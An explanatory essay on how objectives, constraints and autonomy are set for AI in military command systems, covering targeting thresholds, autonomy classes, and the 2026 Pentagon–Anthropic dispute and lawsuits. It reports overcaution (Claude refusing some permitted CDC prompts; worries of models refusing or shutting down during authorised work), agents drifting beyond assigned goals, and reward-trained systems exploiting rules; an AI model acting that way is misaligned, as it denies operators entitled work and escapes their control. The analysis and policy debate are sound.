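# Who sets the objectives, constraints and autonomy of AI in military command systems

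## Military command and the AI tools inside it

Military command and control is the exercise of authority by a commander over forces to accomplish a mission. A state's command architecture is the people, procedures, communications and equipment this requires, from political leaders down to the crew of a single weapon. Over the past decade, armed forces have put artificial intelligence into many parts of it. Programs now pick out vehicles in drone video, rank possible targets, draft plans and steer missiles. People choose each program's objective, constraints and degree of autonomy. The person choosing may be a minister, a general, a procurement official, a contractor's engineer or a soldier at a screen, and it can take some research to find out which.

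### Command layers

"Command" and "control" are different functions, although soldiers usually say them as one phrase. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) defines command as setting the intent and initial conditions, and control as changing the conditions as events unfold. A colonel who orders a battalion to hold a bridge until noon, gives it two artillery batteries and forbids fire into the nearby town is exercising command. If one battery breaks down at ten o'clock and the colonel sends another, the colonel is exercising control. The distinction is useful for software because it describes a function without presupposing who performs it. An observer can note that a program now reassigns the batteries without first settling whether doctrine allows it to.

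Political leaders decide whether to use force, for what purpose and within what broad limits. In the United States, their orders pass to the combatant commanders, senior officers who each answer for a region of the world or for a function such as transport or cyber operations. A combatant commander turns the political purpose into a campaign by deciding which operations to carry out, in what order and with which forces. In September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*). The plan was still taking shape in early December, when *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) described the latest guidance.

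Below the combatant commander, field headquarters assign units, aircraft and ammunition to tasks and approve many of the targets. A ship, squadron or battalion decides how to carry out its task. The weapon crew decides whether the object in the sight is the right target and whether firing now fits the rules of engagement, the orders that state when and how units may use force. Orders never cover everything, so commanders add a commander's intent, a short statement of the purpose and desired end state that subordinates follow when the plan fails.

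A second line of authority, also important for software, runs alongside this one. Under the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as Directive 3000.09, the secretaries of the Army, Navy and Air Force design and develop weapons and certify that operators have the right training. Combatant commanders then use those weapons in ways consistent with their design, testing and approval. So when an officer fires a weapon with some autonomy, people in another part of the department have usually decided years earlier how it will behave.

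### Four kinds of tool

*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) complains that people who argue about "military AI" often mean different systems. It surveys military software from maintenance schedulers to drone swarms and argues that a criticism of one kind of system does not automatically apply to another, so people should specify which system they mean when they debate or regulate it. Four kinds matter most inside a command architecture.

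Perception software identifies and labels objects such as trucks, launchers and trenches in raw sensor data. The best-known case is Project Maven, which the Pentagon set up in April 2017. According to Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang's *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (2024), US drones in the Middle East had gathered more than four million hours of video by 2019. Before Maven, people went through such footage by eye. Thousands of people labelled and curated the data the system needed. Intelligence staffs usually run tools like this, before any decision to strike. The obvious worries are false alarms and skewed training data, though these vary by product. Clearview AI, which has offered its face-recognition system to Ukraine, faces questions about ethnic bias. For a program that transcribes and summarises Russian radio traffic, Wood and colleagues worry more about dialect, since a poorly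 trained model could flag a harmless local expression as suspicious.

Decision-support systems inform or recommend but do not themselves apply force. They date from the 1970s, and many contain no AI. A program that computes an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, for example, always gives the same answer for the same input. Newer systems learn patterns from large amounts of data. Nadibaidze and colleagues sort them by whether they describe past data, make predictions, or recommend a course of action. At the strategic level, such a system might simulate how an adversary would respond to a move. Operational headquarters can use one to find, validate and prioritise targets, and tactical commanders can use one to match a weapon to a target in real time. Most of the uses publicly known by September 2024 were operational or tactical.

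The most disputed example is Lavender, an Israeli system known mainly through journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts. It reportedly combines phone patterns, messaging metadata, social media connections and changes of address into a risk score for each person, then ranks people for possible attack. A companion system, Gospel, proposes buildings and infrastructure as targets. Israel says a human must approve any lethal or destructive action and has compared the software to a glorified spreadsheet. Wood and colleagues are troubled by the error rate of target nomination, and also by how it lets people hand off the judgment about who might live or die, even where a person formally makes the decision.

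Planning agents do more than recommend. An agent is an AI system that carries out several steps towards a goal and chooses its own sources and tools. Richard and colleagues describe one that receives a campaign objective from operational commanders and assigns parts of the problem to subagents. These separately model supply, strike options and intelligence collection, and the main agent combines their answers into courses of action. When the enemy moves or the weather changes, it reorders its own priorities and revises the options without being asked. The example is illustrative, but the Pentagon launched a similar programme, Agent Network, in June 2026 to scan operational data and present commanders with options.

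Agents are hard to assign to a single layer. In another of the sketches, one system translates strategic direction into guidance for lower headquarters, shifts resources between them and sends news back up, while subagents at each level exchange summaries in ordinary language. Richard and colleagues borrow a test from the command theorists Alberts and Hayes, who characterise any command arrangement by who decides what, who communicates with whom and who knows what. An agent changes all three at once, often without anyone in the organisation deciding that it should. It determines what information the commander has to reason with just by choosing which databases to query.

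AI weapon control ranges from "last mile" autonomy, the most limited form, to full mission autonomy. For last mile autonomy, the Ukrainian manufacturer TAF Drones sells a module that keeps a drone on course to its target after jamming cuts the link to the pilot. Under full mission autonomy, the operator gives a broad goal and the system works out its own attack. In a test by the German firm Helsing, its Centaur software flew a Saab Gripen E fighter in simulated air combat against a piloted Gripen, while a human on board supervised. Swarms add the problem of coordination, including what an armed drone does once it loses contact with the others.

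Wood and colleagues argue that the main questions for last-mile weapons are reliability and predictability, and that the worry about handing off judgment largely falls away because people have already set the parameters. To illustrate the reliability question, they cite a South Korean anti-tank missile whose algorithm trained on more than 800,000 image frames, which would make under ten hours of footage if played as cinema film. Running time is a poor measure of training data, however, because the information in still images depends on how varied they are. 800,000 well-chosen frames could carry more information than a thousand hours of footage of the same road.

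Wood and colleagues' main argument is sound for criticisms but weaker for errors, because armed forces connect these tools and an error in one can pass to the next. Nadibaidze and colleagues describe networks of sensors, data and software in which several decision-support systems feed one another at different stages of targeting. If perception software labels a farm lorry as a launcher, the ranking program puts it near the top of a list, and a reliable missile then hits it. Wood and colleagues concede in a footnote that an intelligence tool and a target-nomination tool can make exactly the same mistake, and that only the use of the output makes one mistake graver than the other.

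### Objective, constraint and autonomy level

A car's route planner shows what each of the three settings does. Its objective function, the quantity it tries to make as small as possible, is travel time. The driver has told it to avoid toll roads, and that is a constraint, a limit it must respect while pursuing the objective. In symbols, with $T(r)$ for the time a route $r$ takes and $C(r)$ for the tolls along it, the planner solves

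$$\min_{r} \; T(r) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(r) = 0.$$

Three route planners can solve the same problem and differ only in autonomy level, which is how much the system may do in a given function before a human must decide. When an accident blocks the motorway, one planner displays a faster route and waits for the driver to accept it. Another announces the change and switches unless the driver objects within ten seconds, and a third just switches. An air-defence program could minimise the number of incoming missiles that get through, keep its interceptors out of a civilian air corridor, and either recommend a shot or take it. Its objective, constraints and autonomy level can each be changed without changing the other two.

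Engineers can also train a system towards an objective instead of writing the objective as a formula. In reinforcement learning, the method behind Centaur, they write a reward, which is a score for good outcomes, and the program adjusts its behaviour over many simulated attempts to raise that score. The trained network then flies the aircraft, and it can behave in ways that the people who wrote the reward did not intend. Wood and colleagues note that such systems discover strategies no human would have had the time to find, which makes them attractive but also hard to explain or predict. The US research agency DARPA used this tendency in its Gamebreaker programme, launched in 2020, which set AIs to find imbalances in commercial war games and exploit the rules.

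A third way is to give a language model an instruction. Suppose the driver types, "Get me to the airport quickly, no tolls, and I hate the ring road." The model has to interpret an objective, a constraint and a dislike that falls somewhere between the two. Operators give military agents goals in much the same form, stating an objective but no procedure. Richard and colleagues warn that a high-level goal often leaves the limits of the agent's authority ambiguous. The agent may also change its priorities as circumstances change, and end up pursuing something the operator did not assign. They infer these problems from the general properties of agents, and nobody has yet published trials from a working headquarters showing how often the problems occur.

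### In the loop, on the loop

The United States has official classes of autonomy for weapons, but not for the other tools. The definitions date from January 2023, and the White House told the Pentagon in a 2026 memorandum to review and update them.

A semi-autonomous weapon may "only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The weapon can still find and track potential targets, draw the operator's attention to them, prioritise the selected ones, time the shot and home in on the target. "Fire and forget" missiles are in this category. An autonomous weapon, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator." (Many quotations use the 2012 wording, "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that "human" had been removed, but the meaning is the same because the directive defines an operator as a person.)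 Operator-supervised autonomous weapons are a subset of autonomous weapons, designed so that an operator can step in and stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches these classes to the phrases that dominate public debate. The human is "in the loop" with a semi-autonomous weapon, because it engages only targets a person has selected. With a supervised weapon, the human is "on the loop", watching and able to halt it, and with a fully autonomous weapon, the human is "out of the loop". Contrary to news reports, US policy does not require a human in the loop. It calls for commanders and operators to be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A separate Congressional Research Service note (2026) explains that a person can meet that standard by assessing the situation and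 deciding to deploy a weapon that then operates autonomously.

The classes depend on the operator's role and indicate little about how advanced the machine is. The Israeli Harpy drone, which has been able to find and attack enemy radars since the early 1990s, is arguably autonomous because the US definition of a specific target group excludes general classes such as "enemy radars". A far more advanced drone that pursues only the tank its operator selected is semi-autonomous. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a case in which doctrine determines the class. Anduril's Altius drones can reportedly fly an entire mission unaided, and the company has marketed them with an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision on each target. The same drone would change class if that procedure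 changed. Outsiders can therefore struggle to classify a weapon even after its use. A 2021 UN report described Turkish Kargu-2 drones attacking retreating forces in Libya without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drones were fully autonomous, but the manufacturer disputes this.

A delay between launch and arrival can also make a weapon hard to classify. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a particular formation of enemy tanks, spotted twenty minutes earlier. That formation is a specific target group, so the swarm counts as semi-autonomous at launch. By the time it arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks that seem to belong to the original formation, it is hard to say whether the commander or the software selected those targets. The directive does not specify how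 narrowly a target group must be defined.

The directive's scheme does not cover planning agents, because it excludes systems that are not weapons. People still describe these agents as having a human in the loop, because a commander reviews what they propose. Nadibaidze and colleagues caution that having a human in or on the loop does not guarantee any particular quality of involvement. For example, an officer who approves an agent's plan is in the loop, even though the agent may have chosen which reports went into it.

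## Which design choices are policy decisions

An officer who approves an agent's plan also accepts choices that other people made months earlier, such as the confidence score a program must reach before it labels a lorry as a launcher. Engineers make thousands of choices in building a military system. Most of these, like the format of a video file, need nobody else's approval, but a few determine who faces a greater risk of dying. Both kinds can appear as numbers in a settings file, so somebody has to sort them before anyone can decide who should make each choice.

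### The price inside a threshold

Suppose a program scans drone video of a district that contains 50 hostile vehicles and 1,000 civilian ones. It scores each vehicle and flags those above a threshold. With a strict threshold, it flags 30 hostile vehicles and 10 civilian ones. With a loose threshold, it flags 45 hostile vehicles and 50 civilian ones.

Engineering fixes which pairs of numbers are available. More training data might produce a program that flags 45 hostile vehicles and only 10 civilian ones, and nobody would need to debate whether to use it. Until then somebody has to choose between the two settings, and that means pricing 15 more hostile vehicles found against 40 more civilian vehicles flagged. Let $m$ be the harm of missing a hostile vehicle and $w$ the harm of wrongly flagging a civilian one. The strict setting misses 20 and wrongly flags 10, while the loose setting misses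 5 and wrongly flags 50. The loose setting is better only if

$$5m + 50w < 20m + 10w, \quad \text{that is,} \quad \frac{m}{w} > \frac{40}{15} \approx 2.7.$$

More testing would pin down the counts of vehicles, but it can't show whether a missed launcher is worse than 2.7 wrong flags.

Two common statistical measures lead to opposite choices here, so an engineer can't avoid the question by picking the setting that scores best.

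| | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile vehicles flagged (of 50) | 30 | 45 |
| Civilian vehicles flagged (of 1,000) | 10 | 50 |
| Accuracy (share of all vehicles sorted correctly) | 97.1% | 94.8% |
| Youden index (share of hostile flagged + share of civilian not flagged − 1) | 0.59 | 0.85 |

Accuracy and the Youden index give different results because they weigh errors differently. Accuracy counts missing a hostile vehicle the same as wrongly flagging a civilian one. The Youden index uses the share of each group that is misclassified, and this district has twenty civilian vehicles for every hostile one, so the index counts one miss the same as twenty wrong flags.

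Doctors face the same problem with tumours. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) rejects the Youden index as a way to set a threshold and recommends medical arguments instead. If surgeons perform advanced surgery whenever the chance of malignancy reaches 10%, they accept up to nine such operations on benign tumours for each one on a cancer. The general rule takes two lines to derive, as *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) does for the allocation of donor kidneys. Let $p$ be the probability that a vehicle is hostile, and count a wrong flag as 1 and a miss as $\beta$. Flagging the vehicle has an expected cost of $1-p$ and leaving it alone has an expected cost of $\beta p$, so flagging is the better choice when

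$$p \ge \frac{1}{1+\beta}.$$

A $\beta$ of 9 gives the surgeons' 10%, and a $\beta$ of 1 gives 50%.

The right ratio depends on what happens after a flag. A ratio in the hundreds might be sensible if an analyst then takes a second look, because a wrong flag wastes only a few minutes, but a wrong flag that leads to a missile strike can kill a family. The law also limits how a commander can use the ratio. The laws of war presume civilian status (Human Rights Watch, 2024), and Neil Davison of the International Committee of the Red Cross said on a 2023 summit panel in The Hague that an algorithm's output is only a technical proxy that supports a legal judgment (Woodcock, 2023, *Decision-Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction*). So a commander can use the ratio to decide which vehicles the staff examine next, but a flag can't by itself make a vehicle lawful to attack. Klaudia Klonowska,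 a researcher in international law on the same panel, asked what level of accuracy is sufficient and whether false positives are the same as collateral damage. Klonowska warned that designers will have to answer such questions if nobody else does.

### Where the argument comes from

In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists can't avoid value judgments, because evidence never makes a hypothesis certain and how much evidence is enough depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling* (Karaca 2021) discusses this alongside Richard Jeffrey's 1956 reply that scientists should supply probabilities and leave the decision to the people who will act on them. Jeffrey imagined a batch of polio vaccine that might contain active virus. A doctor about to inoculate a child and a vet about to inoculate a monkey need different degrees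 of assurance, so a scientist who declares the batch safe once and for all will serve one of them badly. An intelligence map and a strike list fed by the same recognition program also need different degrees of assurance.

Engineers of military software make value judgments before they have any probabilities to report. This complicates Jeffrey's otherwise attractive division of labour, in which engineers report probabilities and somebody with authority decides how much each possible error matters. In 2000, Heather Douglas extended Rudner's argument from accepting theories to accepting methods and data. Karaca applies it to programs that sort cases into two classes, because the people who build them have to decide how heavily to weight errors during the optimisation that produces the model. Johnson, in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, likewise objects to the idea that values enter only through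 the data and the final decisions.

Writers on "values in design" reached a similar view by studying technology and law. *From Bias Mitigation to Bias Negotiation* (2026) restates their central claim that "what looks like a design choice often functions as an allocation of power." In *Procurement as Policy*, Mulligan and Bamberger (2019) apply this claim to governments that buy machine-learning software. They argue that officials make policy when they choose what a system optimises, which variable it predicts and which data it learns from.

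Michael Santoro, a management professor, makes the military version of the argument in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point. In the essay's example, intelligence has linked a threat to a white van, and any white van on the road may be harmless or full of explosives. Santoro argues that the balance between missed threats and civilian harm has to be decided in advance to reflect doctrine, rules of engagement and political accountability, because soldiers under time pressure can't balance the two consistently. Santoro also thinks a last-moment human override is a poor safeguard, but a reader can reject that claim and still agree that someone must be responsible for setting the balance.

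### A sorting test

The vehicle example suggests three questions to ask of any design choice:

- Does it shift risk from one group of people to another?
- Does technical performance leave it open, so that no option is better on every count?
- Would a human officer need authority to make it?

If the answer to all three questions is yes, the choice is a policy decision. The loose threshold moves risk from soldiers, whom an undetected launcher might hit, to civilian drivers. Neither setting is better for both groups. The test for authority is to imagine human lookouts in place of the software. An officer who ordered them to report vehicles as hostile on weaker evidence would be changing how the unit identifies targets, and a lieutenant couldn't do that on a whim. Mulligan and Bamberger use related criteria for civilian agencies, singling out design choices that limit an agency's future discretion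 and normative choices between methods of implementation.

Thresholds are easy to classify as policy decisions, and armed forces seem to recognise this. Human Rights Watch writes that Israeli officers reportedly set the score above which the Lavender system could mark a person as a target. If so, the military made the choice. The test covers only who decides, so an officer with full authority could meet it and still set a terrible threshold.

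Training labels probably deserve more attention than they get. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) describes Lavender as a system in which people specify the attributes of a Hamas member and the machine finds Palestinians who match. Human Rights Watch believes that it uses a somewhat different technique, learning from a set of people labelled as members and a large unlabelled population. Either way, someone decides who counts as a member of an armed group, which is a policy decision even if engineers choose how many examples to collect. Fortune (2024), summarising an investigation by +972 Magazine, reported that the training data included some civil defence workers. A program trained on their data may give higher scores to other people with similar movements and phone use. Testing may not expose the mistake, because engineers usually measure accuracy against the same labels.

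Some labelling choices are also outside everyone's authority. Davison gave the example of targeting men of a certain age who carry weapons in a certain area, which is not a lawful basis for an attack. An algorithm that learns this pattern has an unlawful practice built into it, and a general's approval wouldn't make it lawful.

Default settings are policy decisions that people can make without noticing. *The What-If Tool* (2019) describes a civilian program for probing machine-learning models, in which users can enter how bad one kind of error is relative to the other. If they enter nothing, the program uses a ratio of 1.0, which treats the errors as equally bad, and looks for the most accurate threshold. In the district above, it would pick the strict setting over the loose one, although nobody had decided that a missed launcher and a wrong flag were equally bad. *Administrative Law's Fourth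 Settlement* (2026) uses the phrase "values laundering" for hiding normative choices behind an algorithm's apparent neutrality.

When the program flags more vehicles than analysts can check, the order of the list determines which ones anyone looks at. The loose setting produces 95 flags, for example, and analysts might have time for 40. Sorting by the program's confidence puts a clearly visible supply truck above a half-hidden launcher, though it seems neutral. Sorting by military value requires somebody to state how many supply trucks a launcher is worth. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) describes the same thing in civilian services, where need becomes a predicted cost and merit becomes a score before anyone makes the apparent decision. Somebody with authority should choose what the list is sorted by, even if engineers choose the sorting algorithm.

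A time-out combines a technical fact with a policy choice. Engineers can measure how long a missile takes to arrive and how quickly an operator responds, but those numbers don't determine what the system should do if the operator hasn't answered. Holding fire leaves the risk with the ship's crew, while firing shifts it to whoever is aboard the object on the radar, which may be an airliner. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, wants the rules to set a minimum time. According to its *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), this would make semi-autonomous operation the default and fully autonomous engagement an exception tailored to the mission.

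Interface design is the hardest to sort, because most of it is a matter for designers and its effect on risk is indirect. Designers can choose the colours of a map without policy guidance, for example, unless the colours make a hospital hard to see. Jurriaan van Diggelen, a Dutch researcher who also spoke on the panel that Woodcock reported, compared two ways to present advice. A program can show the action with the highest probability, or it can show several actions with the pros and cons of each, which helps the user think more critically. Human staff officers filter options for a general every day, but they follow the general's guidance about what to bring forward. A display that leaves out a slower plan with fewer expected civilian deaths needs similar guidance.

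### Objections

Critics can reply that every engineering choice involves values, since even the choice of programming language affects when a system is ready, and so who has it when a war starts. Sterkenburg, in *Values in Machine Learning*, grants this but, following the philosopher Ward, treats it as trivial, because every choice qualifies if values only have to cause it or be affected by it. It is more useful to ask what reasons justify the choice. Sterkenburg finds that many choices in machine learning have good epistemic reasons, meaning reasons to do with getting the right answer, although other value judgments still enter when engineers put those choices into practice. In the sorting test, the question about technical performance is used to identify such reasons.

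Karaca points out that the same data can support several models that give different results. Two versions of a program that identifies hostile vehicles might each flag 45 hostile and 50 civilian vehicles, but one wrongly flags farm lorries and the other buses. Overall performance can't settle the choice between them, and that choice matters to bus passengers. Yet almost any change in training will swap a few errors for others, and no minister can rule on them all. Engineers should therefore refer a choice upwards only if it shifts a material amount of risk, and somebody with authority has to say how much is material. Mulligan and Bamberger don't ask for policymaking procedures in every technology purchase either, as The Regulatory Review's *Procuring the Algorithmic State With Better Policy Analysis* explains.

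Armed forces already write requirements before they buy, so they can make this choice without a new institution. A requirement to find 80% of hostile vehicles rules out the strict setting, so whoever signs it has made the choice. But the signatory may never have seen the figure of 40 extra civilian vehicles, and a requirement to find 60% would allow both settings and leave the contractor to pick.

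The record of civilian agencies is discouraging. Wisconsin's courts used a commercial program, COMPAS, to assess offenders' risk of committing further crimes. Mulligan and Bamberger report that a challenge reached the state's supreme court, but the courts could not determine how the program used gender, which the state had apparently left to the vendor. They also cite a study by Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman, who asked 42 agencies in 23 states for records on six algorithmic programs. Only one jurisdiction could supply the algorithm and details of its development. Military buyers generally write longer specifications than county courts do, so these cases are better evidence of what can go wrong in defence than of how often it does.

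Requirements also go out of date. Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, note that a supplier can update a model after delivery and change its pattern of errors. They propose keeping escalation thresholds, use restrictions and control over versions in a state-owned software layer, but the proposal is conceptual and untested. ARI wants certification before the contract is awarded because, it argues, the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in the field.

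Commanders' stronger complaint is that a setting that suits one district can be wrong in the next. Suppose the program moves to a district with 10 hostile vehicles and 1,000 civilian ones. At the same detection rates, the strict setting flags 6 of the hostile vehicles and the loose setting 9. The loose setting now finds only 3 more hostile vehicles for the same 40 extra wrong flags, so the break-even ratio rises from 2.7 to about 13. If an official had settled on a ratio of 5 and therefore locked the program to the loose setting, it would now be using the wrong setting.

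So officials should set the ratio, or a permitted range for it, and let commanders move the threshold. This fits mission command, which is how many Western forces say they operate. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) describes it as leaders stating their intent, setting the risk threshold and trusting subordinates with the execution. Santoro is stricter and says that the balance is not a judgment to make in the field. But Santoro's reasons, stress and lack of time, apply much more to a soldier with ten seconds to decide than to a brigade headquarters with a day to plan.

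Officials may also lack the skill to set parameters. Few generals could say what a threshold of 0.27 does, but they can say how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) explains that rating a miss four times as bad as a false alarm means accepting four false alarms to avoid one miss. Factory managers already make a similar judgment when they decide whether to approve a production process. *Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples* (2026) asks them only how much worse it is to approve a bad process than to reject a good one, without putting a money value on either. It suggests a ratio of 20 or more for safety-critical parts and often 5 to 10 for consumer goods. Engineers can also show the consequences in advance, as the kidney researchers did by choosing seven ratios between 0.1 and 9 before reporting their results. An official could then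 compare how many vehicles of each kind the program would flag at each ratio.

None of this makes the chosen number correct. Uygun Tunc and Tunc (2025) argue in *Inductive Risks and Evidential Thresholds* that people who use social values to set thresholds for scientific claims run into the same arbitrariness they hoped to escape. A general who picks a ratio of 5 probably can't show that 4 would have been wrong. The same is true of a speed limit. But a legislature or an inquiry can ask the general to justify the number and can order a different one, which it can't easily do with a default nobody knew about.

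## Who may set objectives, limits and autonomy

The general who picks a ratio of 5 writes only part of a system's instructions. Congress can ban a use, a contractor can add a rule to the system prompt (the standing text that a language model reads before each task), and a soldier can change a setting on a screen. In the United States the powers divide roughly like this:

| Who | What they can set | By what means | Who can overrule them |
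|---|---|---|---|
| Congress | Banned uses, budgets, which commands exist | Statute | Courts, on constitutional grounds; a later Congress |
| President | Policy for all agencies | Memorandum or executive order | Congress, courts |
| Defense secretary | Weapons policy, standard contract terms | Directive or memorandum | President, Congress, courts |
| Combatant commander | Missions, and how much of a system's autonomy to use | Operational orders | Secretary, President |
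| Programme office | Required performance, acceptance tests | Specification and contract | Senior service and department officials |
| Integrator | The data, tools and instructions a model receives | System prompt and surrounding software | Programme office |
| Model developer | What a model tends to do and refuse | Training and usage policy | A customer can reject or replace the model, but can't rewrite it by order |
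| Operator | The task, and any settings left open | Prompts and run-time settings | Any superior officer |

Legal authority shrinks towards the bottom of the table, but technical control doesn't. If Congress outlaws a use, the software will go on doing it until somebody retrains the model, adds a filter or tells the operators to stop. A developer can't give soldiers orders, but a refusal trained into a model can stop a user of any rank. In 2025, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, Anthropic's language model, and Claude refused some of its prompts. The agency was entitled to do the work, but it still needed Anthropic and its partners to arrange suitable access.

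Some of the parties in the table also don't deal with one another directly. Open Magazine's *The Claude War* describes how Claude reached classified networks through a November 2024 partnership with Amazon Web Services and the defence software company Palantir. Anthropic's usage policy bound those partners, so a programme office that buys a platform can inherit limits it never negotiated.

### The two uses Anthropic refused

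The Pentagon and Anthropic have spent 2026 fighting over how far a developer may limit military use of its AI. In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded agreements worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Anthropic's terms for military customers were looser than its commercial ones and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They capped the level of autonomy by prohibiting lethal autonomous warfare, and they ruled out one purpose, mass surveillance of Americans. The department knew about both prohibitions when it gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

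In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Defense Department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped all but two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the refusal in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei thought Claude was too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. He also argued that AI makes kinds of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. According to Built In, relations worsened when news came out that the military had used Claude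 during the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the technology's use in an operation. Amodei told the department that the company had no objection to that use.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and called the concerns "understandable", but said no vendor would hold a veto over the department. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Otherwise Hegseth would label the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

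### Sanctions and lawsuits

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase them out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designation of 3 March was much narrower and excluded Anthropic from supplying national security systems.

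xAI, by contrast, had agreed on 23 February to let the military use its Grok model in classified systems for all lawful uses. OpenAI announced a deal within hours of the ban, reportedly with a "safety layer", which Amodei called "safety theater" in a leaked memo to staff. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei apologised for the memo's tone and said OpenAI had later described the deal as confusing. Google had an agreement of the same size as the others, and Hegseth's January instruction did not exempt Google.

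Hegseth had used two procurement statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the sanctions in March and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. Lin found that the government had punished the company for its speech, given it no chance to respond first and misapplied the statute, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memorandum in which Michael warned of "backdoors" and of Anthropic disabling Claude during a war.

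The evidence before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California contradicted this. Anthropic can't see the military's prompts, and it can't alter or shut down a model after delivery. It has to train a replacement to change one, and the department and its cloud providers test the replacement before approving it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model and relied instead on its loss of trust in the company. Lin doubted that the fear of sabotage was sincere. The day after signing off on the designation, the department was still negotiating a contract, and Michael wrote to Amodei that "we are very close here." The threat to invoke the Defense Production Act also implied that the company was essential.

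On 3 September, Michael posted that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*, 2026). The designation under the second statute still stood because the federal appeals court in Washington had refused in April to suspend it. On 25 September, that court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop Claude from doing work the department considered authorised (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The majority also rejected the retaliation claim that Lin had accepted.

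Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed panel rulings favoring the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude.

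### Which side is right

The Pentagon has a good argument about democracy. Voters can remove a president and Congress can cut a secretary's budget, but neither can dismiss Anthropic's chief executive. This should worry even people who like both of the company's limits, because the next supplier may have worse ones. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, adds that it is hard to plan operations when a mission-critical vendor reserves control over lawful uses. For example, Michael alleged in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders said at a December 2025 meeting that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a limit. A commander facing incoming missiles would not have time to wait for the company to respond. The appeals court majority took the operational worry seriously, writing of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly"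 (Reuters' *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026)).

Anthropic's best argument is about reliability, since a developer knows how its model fails better than most customers do. Setting limits on that basis doesn't give the developer control of military operations, just as publishing a crane's maximum load doesn't give the manufacturer control of the building site. Anthropic stated its limits before anyone signed, had no technical means of enforcing them and offered to help the department move to another supplier. "Lawful" is also a weaker limit than it sounds, because US policy on autonomous weapons is mostly in a Pentagon directive that a defense secretary can rewrite. A supplier that accepts any lawful use therefore accepts whatever level of autonomy a later secretary allows, within the laws of war.

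The crane comparison fits only some of Anthropic's limits. A limit based on today's error rate should lapse when the model improves, but Amodei's objection to mass surveillance would apply even to a perfect model. Anthropic also said that dropping the limits would contradict its "deeply held values", so it was setting policy as well as describing a product. It was entitled to do so as a seller, and the Pentagon was equally entitled to buy elsewhere, as Lin accepted. The government needed a further argument to treat a refusal to sell on its terms as a risk of sabotage, and that argument looks weak for the models the government already had.

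The worry is stronger for models that don't exist yet. Anthropic can't change a delivered copy of Claude, but it trains the next one, and a refusal that appears only in some rare wartime situation might go unnoticed in testing. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). But the same worry applies to developers that accept the Pentagon's clause, because no one can tell from a signed contract what training has done to a model.

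### What NSPM-11 changes

President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June, while both cases were in progress. It requires agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can prevent the use of an AI system that forces depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval.

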